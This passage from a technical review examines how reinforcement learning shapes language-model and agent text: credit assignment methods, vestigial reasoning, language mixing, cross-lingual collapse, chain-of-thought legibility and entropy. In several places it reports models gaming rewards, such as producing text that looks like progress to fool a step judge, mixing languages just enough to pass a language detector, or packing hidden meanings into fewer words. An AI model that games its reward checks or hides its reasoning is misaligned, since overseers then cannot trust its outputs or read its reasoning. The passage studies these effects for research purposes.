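*Interference* happens because the same weights produce all of a model's text, so an update meant for one token also changes the probabilities of others. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured how often a training step moved these probabilities in the intended direction. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more probable, but slightly fewer than half of those that already had a probability above 0.75 did. The paper attributes this to improbable tokens, which have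 larger gradients and dominate the update. The result shows that interference can affect a token as strongly as the update meant for it, but not that interference favours odd text. The section after next reports measurements of gradient interference in agents.

Meta's report on its 32-billion-parameter coding model, *CWM* (2025), says that gibberish usually lowers the reward and so declines early in training. Later it can increase "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on agentic software engineering tasks. The gibberish may have appeared in successful trajectories by chance, or it may have been selected because it tended to accompany something useful. The report gives no measurements that would distinguish these explanations. Meta also trained without a KL penalty, which may have contributed to the increase.

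### Why long runs make this worse

The longer a run is, the more text its single score covers. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports that a model may write about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard one. An agent may take over 100 turns. In one setup with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One score for a run of that length reinforces or discourages about 260 times as much text as a score for the easy mathematics problem.

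Long tasks also tend to have fewer successes. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and developers sample eight rollouts per task, all eight fail in 66% of groups. The advantages are then all zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Another 28% of groups have exactly one success. The standard deviation in such a group is 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Any stray sentence in the successful rollout is reinforced more than two and a half times as strongly as it would be in an evenly split group. The effects on irrelevant text still cancel on average, but the updates are fewer and larger, so chance matters more. Meta trained CWM without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give the lone success an advantage of +0.875, compared with +0.5 for a success in an evenly split group.

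Padding can also reduce the per-token penalty for failure. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so with an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in a 1,000-token failure but only −0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. *CWM* also removes this division, because dividing by length encourages long attempts at hard problems.

Finally, an agent's context fills with tool outputs that the model did not write. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Training normally leaves the interpreter's output out of the update, but the model still has to continue from that output, which can be very different from the text it learned from. In one rollout they plotted, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn. Stretches of improbable tokens appeared in the second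 and third turns, and the fourth was nonsense. When such a rollout fails, the sound first turn gets the same negative advantage as the nonsense. Xue and colleagues argue that this pushes the policy towards answering in a single turn.

### Vestigial reasoning

The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes that text can remain after it has stopped helping, much as evolution leaves behind organs with no use. Early in training, a certain kind of reasoning accompanies correct answers, so training reinforces both. Later the network learns to produce the answer directly. The reasoning then no longer affects the reward, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it. Updates also become rare as the model improves. At 99.5% accuracy, about 96% of groups of eight attempts are entirely correct and so produce no update.

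The post's main experiment uses a model trained to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. With its usual reasoning, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for an analysis. The post concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

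That conclusion seems too strong. The error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%, but a coin flip would be wrong half the time, so the reasoning may still have helped the model answer correctly. The post has better evidence that correlation shapes the text. With other hidden rules, training tended to increase mentions of the relevant attribute if those mentions had correlated with correct answers in the original model, and to decrease them if they had correlated with wrong answers.

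A commenter objected that useless text would mostly disappear if training penalized length, rewarded only outcomes and used the same kinds of inputs as the test. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, since each useless token would then lower the reward, but advised against it because it could encourage the model to pack hidden meanings into fewer words.

Unneeded reasoning can disappear during training. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on particular tasks and found that the models eventually solved them without explicit reasoning. By contrast, *Backtracking is Decorative* examined interruptions that reasoning models still write, such as "Wait, ...". Removing the internal signal behind these interruptions roughly halved their frequency without changing the accuracy of several model families. This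 suggests that many interruptions don't help a trained model. To call them vestigial, we would also need evidence that they helped earlier in training.

### Credit for individual turns

If one score is too coarse, developers can try to give each turn its own advantage. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, GiGPO, that does this without extra rollouts. Several attempts at a task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of a shopping site. GiGPO collects every action the agent took from that state and compares what followed.

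The comparison uses the *discounted return*, which multiplies a later reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Suppose that in one rollout an agent on a search page opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it, for a reward of 1. In another rollout it clicks "next page" and eventually fails. With $\gamma = 0.95$, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the step advantages are:

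| Action from the search page | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item, then recover | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Click "next page", then fail | 0 | −0.60 |

GiGPO adds this step advantage to the ordinary advantage of the whole rollout. The ranking is sensible, but choosing the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered from it.

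Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with eight rollouts per group. The extra computation took about half a second of each six-minute iteration. Two later papers also included GiGPO in their comparisons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Yin and colleagues used three web research benchmarks: BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch.

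| Task | Model | Tested by | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Feng and colleagues | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | Feng and colleagues | 66.1% | 72.8% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues | 62.4% | 81.1% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues | 57.7% | 56.6% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 82.7% |
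| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-32B | Yin and colleagues | 33.3% | 38.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | Yin and colleagues | 27.7% | 26.1% |
| GAIA | Gemma4-E4B | Yin and colleagues | 34.3% | 13.3% |
| xBench-DeepSearch | Gemma4-E4B | Yin and colleagues | 11.3% | 12.0% |

GiGPO's gain on ALFWorld held up, but its results elsewhere are mixed. ALFWorld suits GiGPO because more than 65% of its states recur. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that exact matches between states may be hard to find in more complex environments, and say that without matches GiGPO becomes GRPO. Reverting to GRPO can't explain the result on GAIA, where GiGPO did far worse than GRPO and also worse than the untrained model, which scored 23.4%. Discounting may be part of the problem, since it favours actions taken shortly before success. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GiGPO took 6.7 turns on average,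 compared with 10.8 under GRPO, and never opened a document containing the needed evidence.

Yin and colleagues' own method, Self-Credit, has the agent point out its important turns. When the context gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the turns where it found evidence. The training code then compares citations across the group. A turn in a successful rollout gets extra credit if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a matching turn. A turn in a failed rollout can get an increased penalty if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite a matching turn.

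This raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 47.0% for the larger Qwen3 model and 40.6% for the smaller one, and accuracy on GAIA to 39.2%. An agent could cite every turn to collect the extra credit on all of them, so the method checks citations against results. Without the increased penalty for repeated failures, the smaller model searched excessively, failed to commit to an answer and scored only 26.5%. Uncited turns in a successful rollout keep their full positive advantage, so training still reinforces irrelevant text in them, though that text gets less credit than the cited evidence.

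### Credit for individual tokens

A turn can contain a page of reasoning and a one-line command. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) notes that existing methods for agents do not explicitly separate the two when assigning credit. Several recent methods therefore assign credit to individual tokens.

*VETTA* (2026) adds a correction for each token to the advantage of its turn, and the corrections average zero over the turn. In one successful ALFWorld run, an agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. The turn in which it picked up the book had an advantage of 2.348. The word "take" got a correction of +0.180 and "from" got −0.695, so "from" still had an advantage of about 1.65. Training would discourage a stray sentence in that turn only if its tokens got corrections below −2.348.

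*How Much, Then Where* (2026) first sets the credit for each action and then divides it among the action's tokens. The total doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so an agent can't earn more credit by writing a longer action. Other methods, which *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) reviews, give more weight to tokens where the policy was uncertain, on the theory that these are the real decisions. This could give irrelevant text more weight, because a model may also be uncertain when it drifts off topic.

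### Process rewards

A *process reward* scores the steps of a rollout as well as its result. Ideally, a step's reward would equal the change that step makes to the probability of success. An irrelevant sentence about the weather would then earn zero even in a successful rollout.

One way to estimate that change is to restart the task from just before and just after the step, let the policy finish it several times from each point, and compare the success rates. This takes a lot of compute, since eight continuations per turn would add 512 partial rollouts for a single 64-turn rollout. The estimates are also noisy. A success rate of 50% measured on eight attempts has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so a useless step would often get a substantial reward or penalty by chance.

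Using a model to judge each step takes less compute, but its judgments may be wrong. Zhang argues that learned critics, process reward models and language-model judges are only proxies for causal credit until someone checks them against continuations or real interventions. Text logs may not even show whether an action helped. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the reward is always 1. The resulting log is consistent with either action being better on average. The policy can also learn to exploit the judge by producing text that looks like progress, which can earn a reward whether or not it helps.

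### Filtering out bad runs

Developers can also discard the rollouts where credit is most likely to be wrong, instead of dividing the credit more finely. SimpleTIR, a method from Xue and colleagues, excludes a whole rollout from the update if it has any *void turns*, which contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. These turns are often fragments of code, repetitive text or responses that stop too early.

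Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, SimpleTIR reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, while ordinary multi-turn training peaked at 20.8%. Stopping a rollout at its void turn but still training on it gave 26.1%, which supports the idea that penalizing the earlier turns harms training. Ignoring the least probable tokens gave 23.3%.

SimpleTIR catches only broken turns, so a turn with three irrelevant paragraphs followed by working code passes and gets full credit. It also never directly penalizes void turns. Xue and colleagues caution that void turns may not be a useful signal in other kinds of task.

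Another filter, used in DAPO, discards groups in which every rollout gets the same result. Wang and colleagues found that it could remove useful training signal. Early in training, every rollout in many groups fails because the agent breaks the required output format, and the agent learns the format from the penalty for those errors. On ALFWorld, the filter lowered GRPO's success rate from 62.4% to 49.6% and GiGPO's from 81.1% to 60.6%. On WebShop, though, it raised GiGPO's from 56.6% to 76.8%.

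To catch gibberish, Meta's filter for CWM rejects a rollout, even a successful one, if any token in it is both rare in general and extremely improbable in context. The token's number in the vocabulary must be above 100,000, where the rarer tokens are, and its probability must be below about 1 in 950,000, roughly a seventh of what it would be if the model picked from its 128,256 tokens at random. Meta reports that this stopped gibberish from increasing and worked better than detectors based only on a token's probability and position. The rule would miss a model that repeats common words, because each repetition makes the next one more probable.

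## Training experiments on language mixing and unreadable reasoning

Language mixing is the easiest kind of drift to study in a training run because a program can count a model's words in each language. Researchers can then check whether the counts change as the score rises, and whether a different reward prevents the change.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, made the problem widely known. DeepSeek attributed the mixing of Chinese and English to the base model, which was trained mainly on text in those two languages. R1-Zero's reward did not discourage the mixing.

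When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. For example, a chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones gets a reward of 0.9 if the target is English. DeepSeek tested this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency declined during training without the reward but held steady with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the output was easier to read.

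We can estimate how large such a reward has to be to discourage language switching. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and reasoning entirely in the prompt's language earns an extra $\lambda$. A policy that stays in that language and is right with probability $p$ earns $p + \lambda$ on average. A policy that switches completely and is right with probability $q$ earns $q$. Switching gives a higher average reward only if $q - p > \lambda$. With no language reward, any improvement in accuracy is enough to favor switching.

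### Cross-lingual collapse

Many models do reason better in English than in other languages. To see what GRPO does with that difference, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, translated into five languages. A correct answer earned the full reward whatever language the reasoning was in. OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) had learned mostly from English text, while Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) were more multilingual. The results for three of the languages, before and after training, were:

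| Prompts | Model | Accuracy | Words in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | OLMo 2 | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Chinese | Llama 3.2 | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5 | 62.1% → 63.4% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Korean | OLMo 2 | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Korean | Llama 3.2 | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Korean | Qwen2.5 | 38.7% → 42.2% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
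| Ukrainian | OLMo 2 | 7.4% → 45.2% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Llama 3.2 | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Qwen2.5 | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

(A second table in the paper gives Llama's starting share of Ukrainian words as 97.9%.) Park and colleagues call the switch to English *cross-lingual collapse*, which happened to OLMo in all five languages. They link it to how little of a language a model saw in pretraining, but the results fit that explanation only loosely. Llama switched to English on Ukrainian prompts but still wrote 84% of its words in Thai on Thai prompts, while Qwen kept writing in Ukrainian but its share of Thai words fell from 87% to 8%.

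Seven of the 15 runs ended with less than 15% of their words in the prompt's language. Those runs gained 33 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 8 points for the others. Part of that difference is due to OLMo, which started from very low scores and so had more to gain. Llama gained 16 points on Thai problems while reasoning mostly in Thai, so models could also improve without switching languages.

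The timing in Llama's Ukrainian run supports a causal link. Between roughly steps 100 and 250, Ukrainian almost vanished from the reasoning and accuracy rose sharply. Park and colleagues attribute this to the kind of selection described in the previous section. A few rollouts happen to be in English, they are correct more often, and their positive advantages make English more likely in the next batch. Unlike the stray sentence about the weather, the English text helps produce the correct answer.

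A test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fits this account. Before training on Chinese problems, it solved 46.4% of the test problems in both languages and another 35.8% only when they were in English. Afterwards it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English. Training seems to have mostly let the model use its existing English ability on Chinese prompts.

If so, the collapse depends on the model sampling some English rollouts. When Park and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 in the Ukrainian run, 81% of the words stayed Ukrainian and accuracy reached 65.6% instead of 70.9%. This somewhat supports the entropy explanation of drift, in which more random sampling produces English rollouts more often and the reward then makes the switch to English permanent.

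Harder problems can also trigger the collapse. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, 94% of Qwen's words were still in Korean. The share fell to 14.5% when a harder set of problems was mixed in. Accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 more difficult problems, was 46.7% with the harder set and 27.1% without it. Supervised fine-tuning on Korean translations of the solutions to both sets kept the reasoning in Korean, but MATH500 accuracy reached only 30.9%.

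Park and colleagues then added a language reward, worth up to 0.5, to Llama's Ukrainian run. The model wrote 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 62.5% accuracy, keeping about half of the 17 points it had gained without the reward. The rule above may explain why 0.5 was enough. Before training, Llama scored 80% on the English problems and 54% on the Ukrainian ones, so switching to English could add only about 26 points of accuracy. Discarding mostly English rollouts and sampling replacements worked slightly better, with 88.0% Ukrainian words and 63.8% accuracy.

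### Switching languages in the middle of a thought

R1-Zero alternated between languages within one chain of thought rather than moving entirely to English. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to find the training stage that produces this mixing. They gave MATH500 in Chinese to models from two families and counted the problems on which each model switched languages at least once.

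| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised examples and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised examples and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% |

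On English prompts, none of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of problems. Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the stage that triggers mixing, but they call this conclusion preliminary because most RLVR models also go through other kinds of training. R1-Zero had no language reward, yet it mixed languages less than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek reported. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because their decoding method always picks the most probable token.

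Checkpoints from a single run are better evidence. Li and colleagues tested saved versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training, this time on English problems. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 73% at step 800 and 100% at step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones (0.68 versus 0.44 at step 800). At step 1,200, single-language responses scored slightly higher. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint, so the step 1,200 comparison probably rests on only nine single-language responses.

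Mixed responses might score higher for reasons other than the mixing, so Li and colleagues also blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese version of MATH500. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 91%. On 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. The paper acknowledges that blocking words can itself hurt performance. For instance, QwQ often writes "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence because the word is one token and less ambiguous than the Chinese terms. Blocking it forces the model to use a phrase it would not have chosen.

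Li and colleagues then tested individual switches by generating the rest of the solution with and without each one. They labelled a switch helpful if only the version with it reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if the outcome was the same. When too few switches occurred naturally, they forced some at points where either language was a likely continuation. Of the 2,670 switches they labelled on the entrance-exam questions, 76% were neutral, 14% helpful and 10% harmful.

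Li and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict how a language switch would affect the outcome. During generation, the probe could block a switch it predicted to be harmful or force one it predicted to be helpful. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions, averaged over five random splits of the data. These gains are too small to support a strong conclusion. Each split left about 24 exam questions for testing, so 2.9 points is less than one question. About three quarters of the switches made no difference to the outcome, which weakens the paper's description of language mixing as "a strategic reasoning behavior".

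### Which language matters more than mixing

Evidence from more languages suggests that the benefit comes from reasoning in a strong language, whether or not the model alternates between languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested R1, several models distilled from it (trained on its outputs) and other reasoning models on questions in 15 languages. They also used logic puzzles in six languages, in which each islander always lies or always tells the truth. Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with the number of islanders. The final answers were mostly in the prompt's language.

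Wang, Lange and colleagues then restricted the scripts that three of the distilled models could use while reasoning. For Hindi prompts, allowing only Latin letters raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%, while allowing only the Hindi script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese prompts, allowing only the prompt's own script worked about as well as no restriction. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing one of them. On these puzzles, models given Chinese prompts therefore lost little or no accuracy when they could not reason in English, which conflicts with the 5.6-point loss that Li and colleagues found on MATH500. The studies used different models and different problems, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

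The internal activations support the same conclusion. Wang, Lange and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the tokens they most resemble. With Hindi prompts, Latin-script tokens dominated until the last few layers, where Hindi appeared. Harder puzzles led to more Latin script in both the activations and the written reasoning. A chain of thought that slips into English may therefore reflect a preference the model already had, which becomes visible when RL removes the pressure to suppress it.

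Mixing can also spread through distillation, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. On the puzzles, the three distilled models mixed languages more than the models they were built from. Wang, Lange and colleagues did not trace the mixing to a particular stage of training, and DeepSeek did not publish the share of each language in the distillation data. R1 itself still mixed languages, especially on French prompts, so its language reward had reduced the problem without removing it.

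### Consistent language at a lower cost

Park and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between accuracy and staying in the prompt's language. Later training methods suggest that the size of this trade-off depends heavily on how developers enforce the language. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called M-Thinker on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. A response containing any language other than the prompt's scores −1, even if the answer is right. A wrong answer in the prompt's language scores 0, so the model can never raise its score by switching languages.

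A correct answer in the right language earns 1, plus up to 1 more if the reasoning resembles the model's own English solution to the same problem. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges the resemblance by comparing intermediate results. The second part is meant to carry the model's ability in English over to the other languages. These are the averages over the five languages on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics benchmark:

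| Training | 1.5B model: consistent | 1.5B model: accuracy | 7B model: consistent | 7B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| RL on accuracy only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

M-Thinker became almost perfectly consistent in its language and still improved on the original model. The version published in July 2026 adds a 4-billion-parameter model and again reports nearly 100% consistency. After one round of training each, the M-Thinker models trailed models trained on accuracy alone by 9 and 14 points. After a second round, they still trailed those one-round models by 4 to 7 points. The gap also varied by language: the 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker matched accuracy-only training in French and Portuguese by the second round but was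 9 points behind in Korean.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a milder reward, with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. At those values, switching languages increases the expected reward if it adds more than about 11 points of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed at least 90% consistent in four languages but never answered entirely in Korean, the language where M-Thinker's first round had the largest deficit (13 points). The smaller model switched away from all five languages, including Portuguese, where the deficit was only 7 points. The 11-point threshold is therefore only a rough guide, as it ignores whether the model ever responds in the right language. The original small model gave consistent responses to just 0.25% of Korean prompts, so it would rarely have had a chance to earn the language reward.

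A strict language check can still miss mixed-language reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, retrained M-Thinker on newer Qwen models. The resulting models often produced low-quality reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with enough of the target language to pass the language detector. They attribute this to the reward for resembling the English solution, which the models could increase by reasoning in their strongest languages. This looks like gaming, and it was a side effect of the language reward meant to prevent drift.

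Their own method, PCS, moves the model into the new language gradually. It first fine-tunes the model on English solutions in which 30% of the lines are in the target language. During RL, a correct response earns an extra 0.1 if enough of its lines are in that language. The threshold starts at 10% and goes up by 10 points whenever at least 90% of the correct responses meet it, until it reaches 95%. These are averages over the same five languages on MMATH:

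| Training | 4B model: lines in the language | 4B model: accuracy | 8B model: lines in the language | 8B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on accuracy only | 1% | 32.9% | 7% | 40.0% |
| RL with a fixed language bonus | 93% | 26.8% | 98% | 31.8% |
| M-Thinker, retrained | 86% | 35.2% | 94% | 38.8% |
| PCS | 98% | 33.0% | 98% | 38.3% |

The fixed bonus lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, while PCS lowered it by 2 points on the larger model and not at all on the smaller one. PCS also started from different fine-tuning data, which may account for some of its advantage. On a second, easier benchmark, PCS lowered accuracy by about 2 points for both models. A simple language reward therefore does reduce accuracy, as DeepSeek and Park and colleagues observed, but the size of the loss depends on the method used to keep reasoning readable.

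In the PCS runs, Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty slowed the change of language, so they replaced the reference model with the current policy whenever the divergence became too large. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting behavior, so it can resist a drift into English in one model and block a deliberate move away from English in another.

### Can another model follow the reasoning?

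Reasoning can stay in English and still become hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller tested for this alongside their theorems on drift. They used three base models, which had only been pretrained: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. They trained each model on GSM8K separately with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for a total of 30 runs.

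They could not measure distance from human language directly, so they measured whether other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed each piece, without the question, to three small chat models. The chat models had to predict the original model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. Reasoning counted as more legible if they predicted that answer more often.

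Sullivan and Koller subtracted the legibility of fine-tuned reasoning from that of RLVR reasoning at each cut, plotted the differences, and summarised each plot by the area under it. A negative area means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference | At similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
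| Gemma 3 | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The last column compares checkpoints with similar scores, so the difference is not just because one model was better at arithmetic. For accuracy before training, a problem counts as solved if either the first or the last answer in the output was right, because the base models kept generating new questions after answering the original one.

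It is hard to tell how large these differences are because the scale of the horizontal axis is unclear. If the axis runs from 0 to 0.9, an area of −0.24 means that readers guessed the answer about 27 percentage points less often on average. If the ten cuts are one unit apart, it means less than 3 points. The smaller figure seems more likely because Qwen's area was +0.56 in a related test, described below. On the 0-to-0.9 scale, that would require an average gap of more than 60 points, even though Sullivan and Koller expect almost no gap at the early cuts.

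Their explanation, the *novelty hypothesis*, is that RLVR changes a model's language when the model has to discover behaviour it did not already have. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, so it did not need a new way of reasoning. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems, so RL had to produce new behaviour. Because the reward did not depend on wording, their wording could change as well.

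The evidence for this is thin because Sullivan and Koller did not vary novelty on its own. They compared three models on one dataset, and the task was familiar only to Qwen, so any other peculiarity of Qwen could explain the result equally well. A stronger test would train the same model on tasks of increasing novelty. Sullivan and Koller also used DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, so the runs don't show whether a penalty would have kept Llama's and Gemma's reasoning legible.

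Cross-lingual collapse is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. The models that Park and colleagues trained could already reason in English, and RL mainly brought that ability out, yet the language of their reasoning changed almost completely. Sullivan and Koller leave open whether switching languages is genuine drift, but if it is, training a skill the model already has can cause a lot of drift.

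The reading test may also underestimate how easily a person could follow RLVR reasoning. The fine-tuned models learned to imitate GSM8K's written solutions, and the chat models that served as readers may have seen many texts in that style. They could have more trouble continuing RLVR reasoning because it is unfamiliar. Most of the examples in the paper are worded oddly but are easy for a person to understand. One RLVR-trained Llama model output "the total cost of the dog is $100", when $100 is the price of grooming it, and another calculated how many jewels Siobhan has as "2 - 25 = 23".

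In the related test, Sullivan and Koller replaced the chat models with the other four runs of the same model and training method. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained with RLVR were worse at following each other's reasoning than fine-tuned runs were. For Qwen, the fine-tuned runs were worse. They conclude that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction, which matches the previous section's prediction for drift caused by chance. However, the fine-tuned runs all copied the same solutions, which probably made their reasoning easy for each other to follow, so the RLVR runs could have done worse even if they had hardly drifted.

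The model's answers depended on its reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller replaced the model's chain of thought with one of similar length from a different problem, the probability of its original answer dropped sharply in nearly every run.

### From small models to large agents

None of these experiments trained an agent. The models answered one mathematics question at a time, and Sullivan and Koller limited responses to 256 tokens. A software agent may write hundreds of times as much over dozens of turns, and the tool outputs between turns can push it into unfamiliar text. A run on GSM8K can't reproduce those conditions or show whether a habit that starts in one turn gets worse in later ones as the agent reads its own earlier writing.

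Model size also matters, but its effect is hard to predict from these results. The controlled runs used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model kept more than 90% of its words in Korean or Chinese, while OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model switched to English in both, so scale alone did not determine the outcome. Li and colleagues and Wang, Lange and colleagues examined much larger models, but only after other developers had trained them, so the effects of RL and the data are hard to separate. The novelty hypothesis would be relevant to a frontier model on tasks it cannot yet do, and a small model's difficulty with school arithmetic may be a poor stand-in for those.

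Word counts also miss nonsense made of English words. A language-consistency reward would give the "Ear illusions" in GPT-5's reasoning a perfect score because both words are English. The same measure would flag a sensible technical term borrowed from another language. It could detect the non-English words in the reasoning of OpenAI's coding model Codex, which a later section covers, but not whether they had a purpose.

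## Agent training runs that end in repeated text and broken tool calls

Several teams have trained agents on tasks with many turns and found that the agents' text broke down. Many describe this in terms of entropy, so it helps to first know how entropy behaves when a model only has to answer one question.

### Entropy in single-turn reasoning

In single-turn RLVR, entropy usually falls early and stays low. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, without a KL penalty. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the policy's next-token entropy, averaged over its responses, fell almost to zero. The first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in validation scores.

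A simple curve fitted the relationship between the validation score $R$ and the entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When the entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. At low entropy, $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so the curve is almost a straight line, and a model that has lost three quarters of its entropy has made about three quarters of its gains. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains reward by losing entropy and stops improving when no entropy is left.

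The fit doesn't prove that low entropy stops the improvement. Both quantities move steadily in one direction during training, and a curve with two adjustable constants can match many such pairs. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their final accuracy did not follow their entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy over the whole run was more informative than its final value. Runs that lost entropy only in the last steps did about as well as runs that kept it.

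The reason entropy falls is on firmer ground. Write $\dot\ell(y)$ for the rate at which training changes $\log \pi(y)$. Differentiating the entropy gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_y \pi(y)\,\dot\ell(y)\,\log\pi(y) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\ \dot\ell(y)\big)$$

The second step works because probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\dot\ell$ is zero. Entropy therefore falls when training mostly raises the probability of text that was already likely, and rises when it mostly raises the probability of unlikely text.

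Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. An update that raises the likely token to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, while one that raises the rare token to 15% increases it to 0.42. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training and found that it stayed mostly positive. They think the models' confidence was fairly well calibrated, so the tokens that led to correct answers were usually ones the models already preferred.

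Low entropy could explain stock phrases, but it does not necessarily produce loops or nonsense, because the policy can settle on a good solution.

### Asymmetric clipping and other remedies

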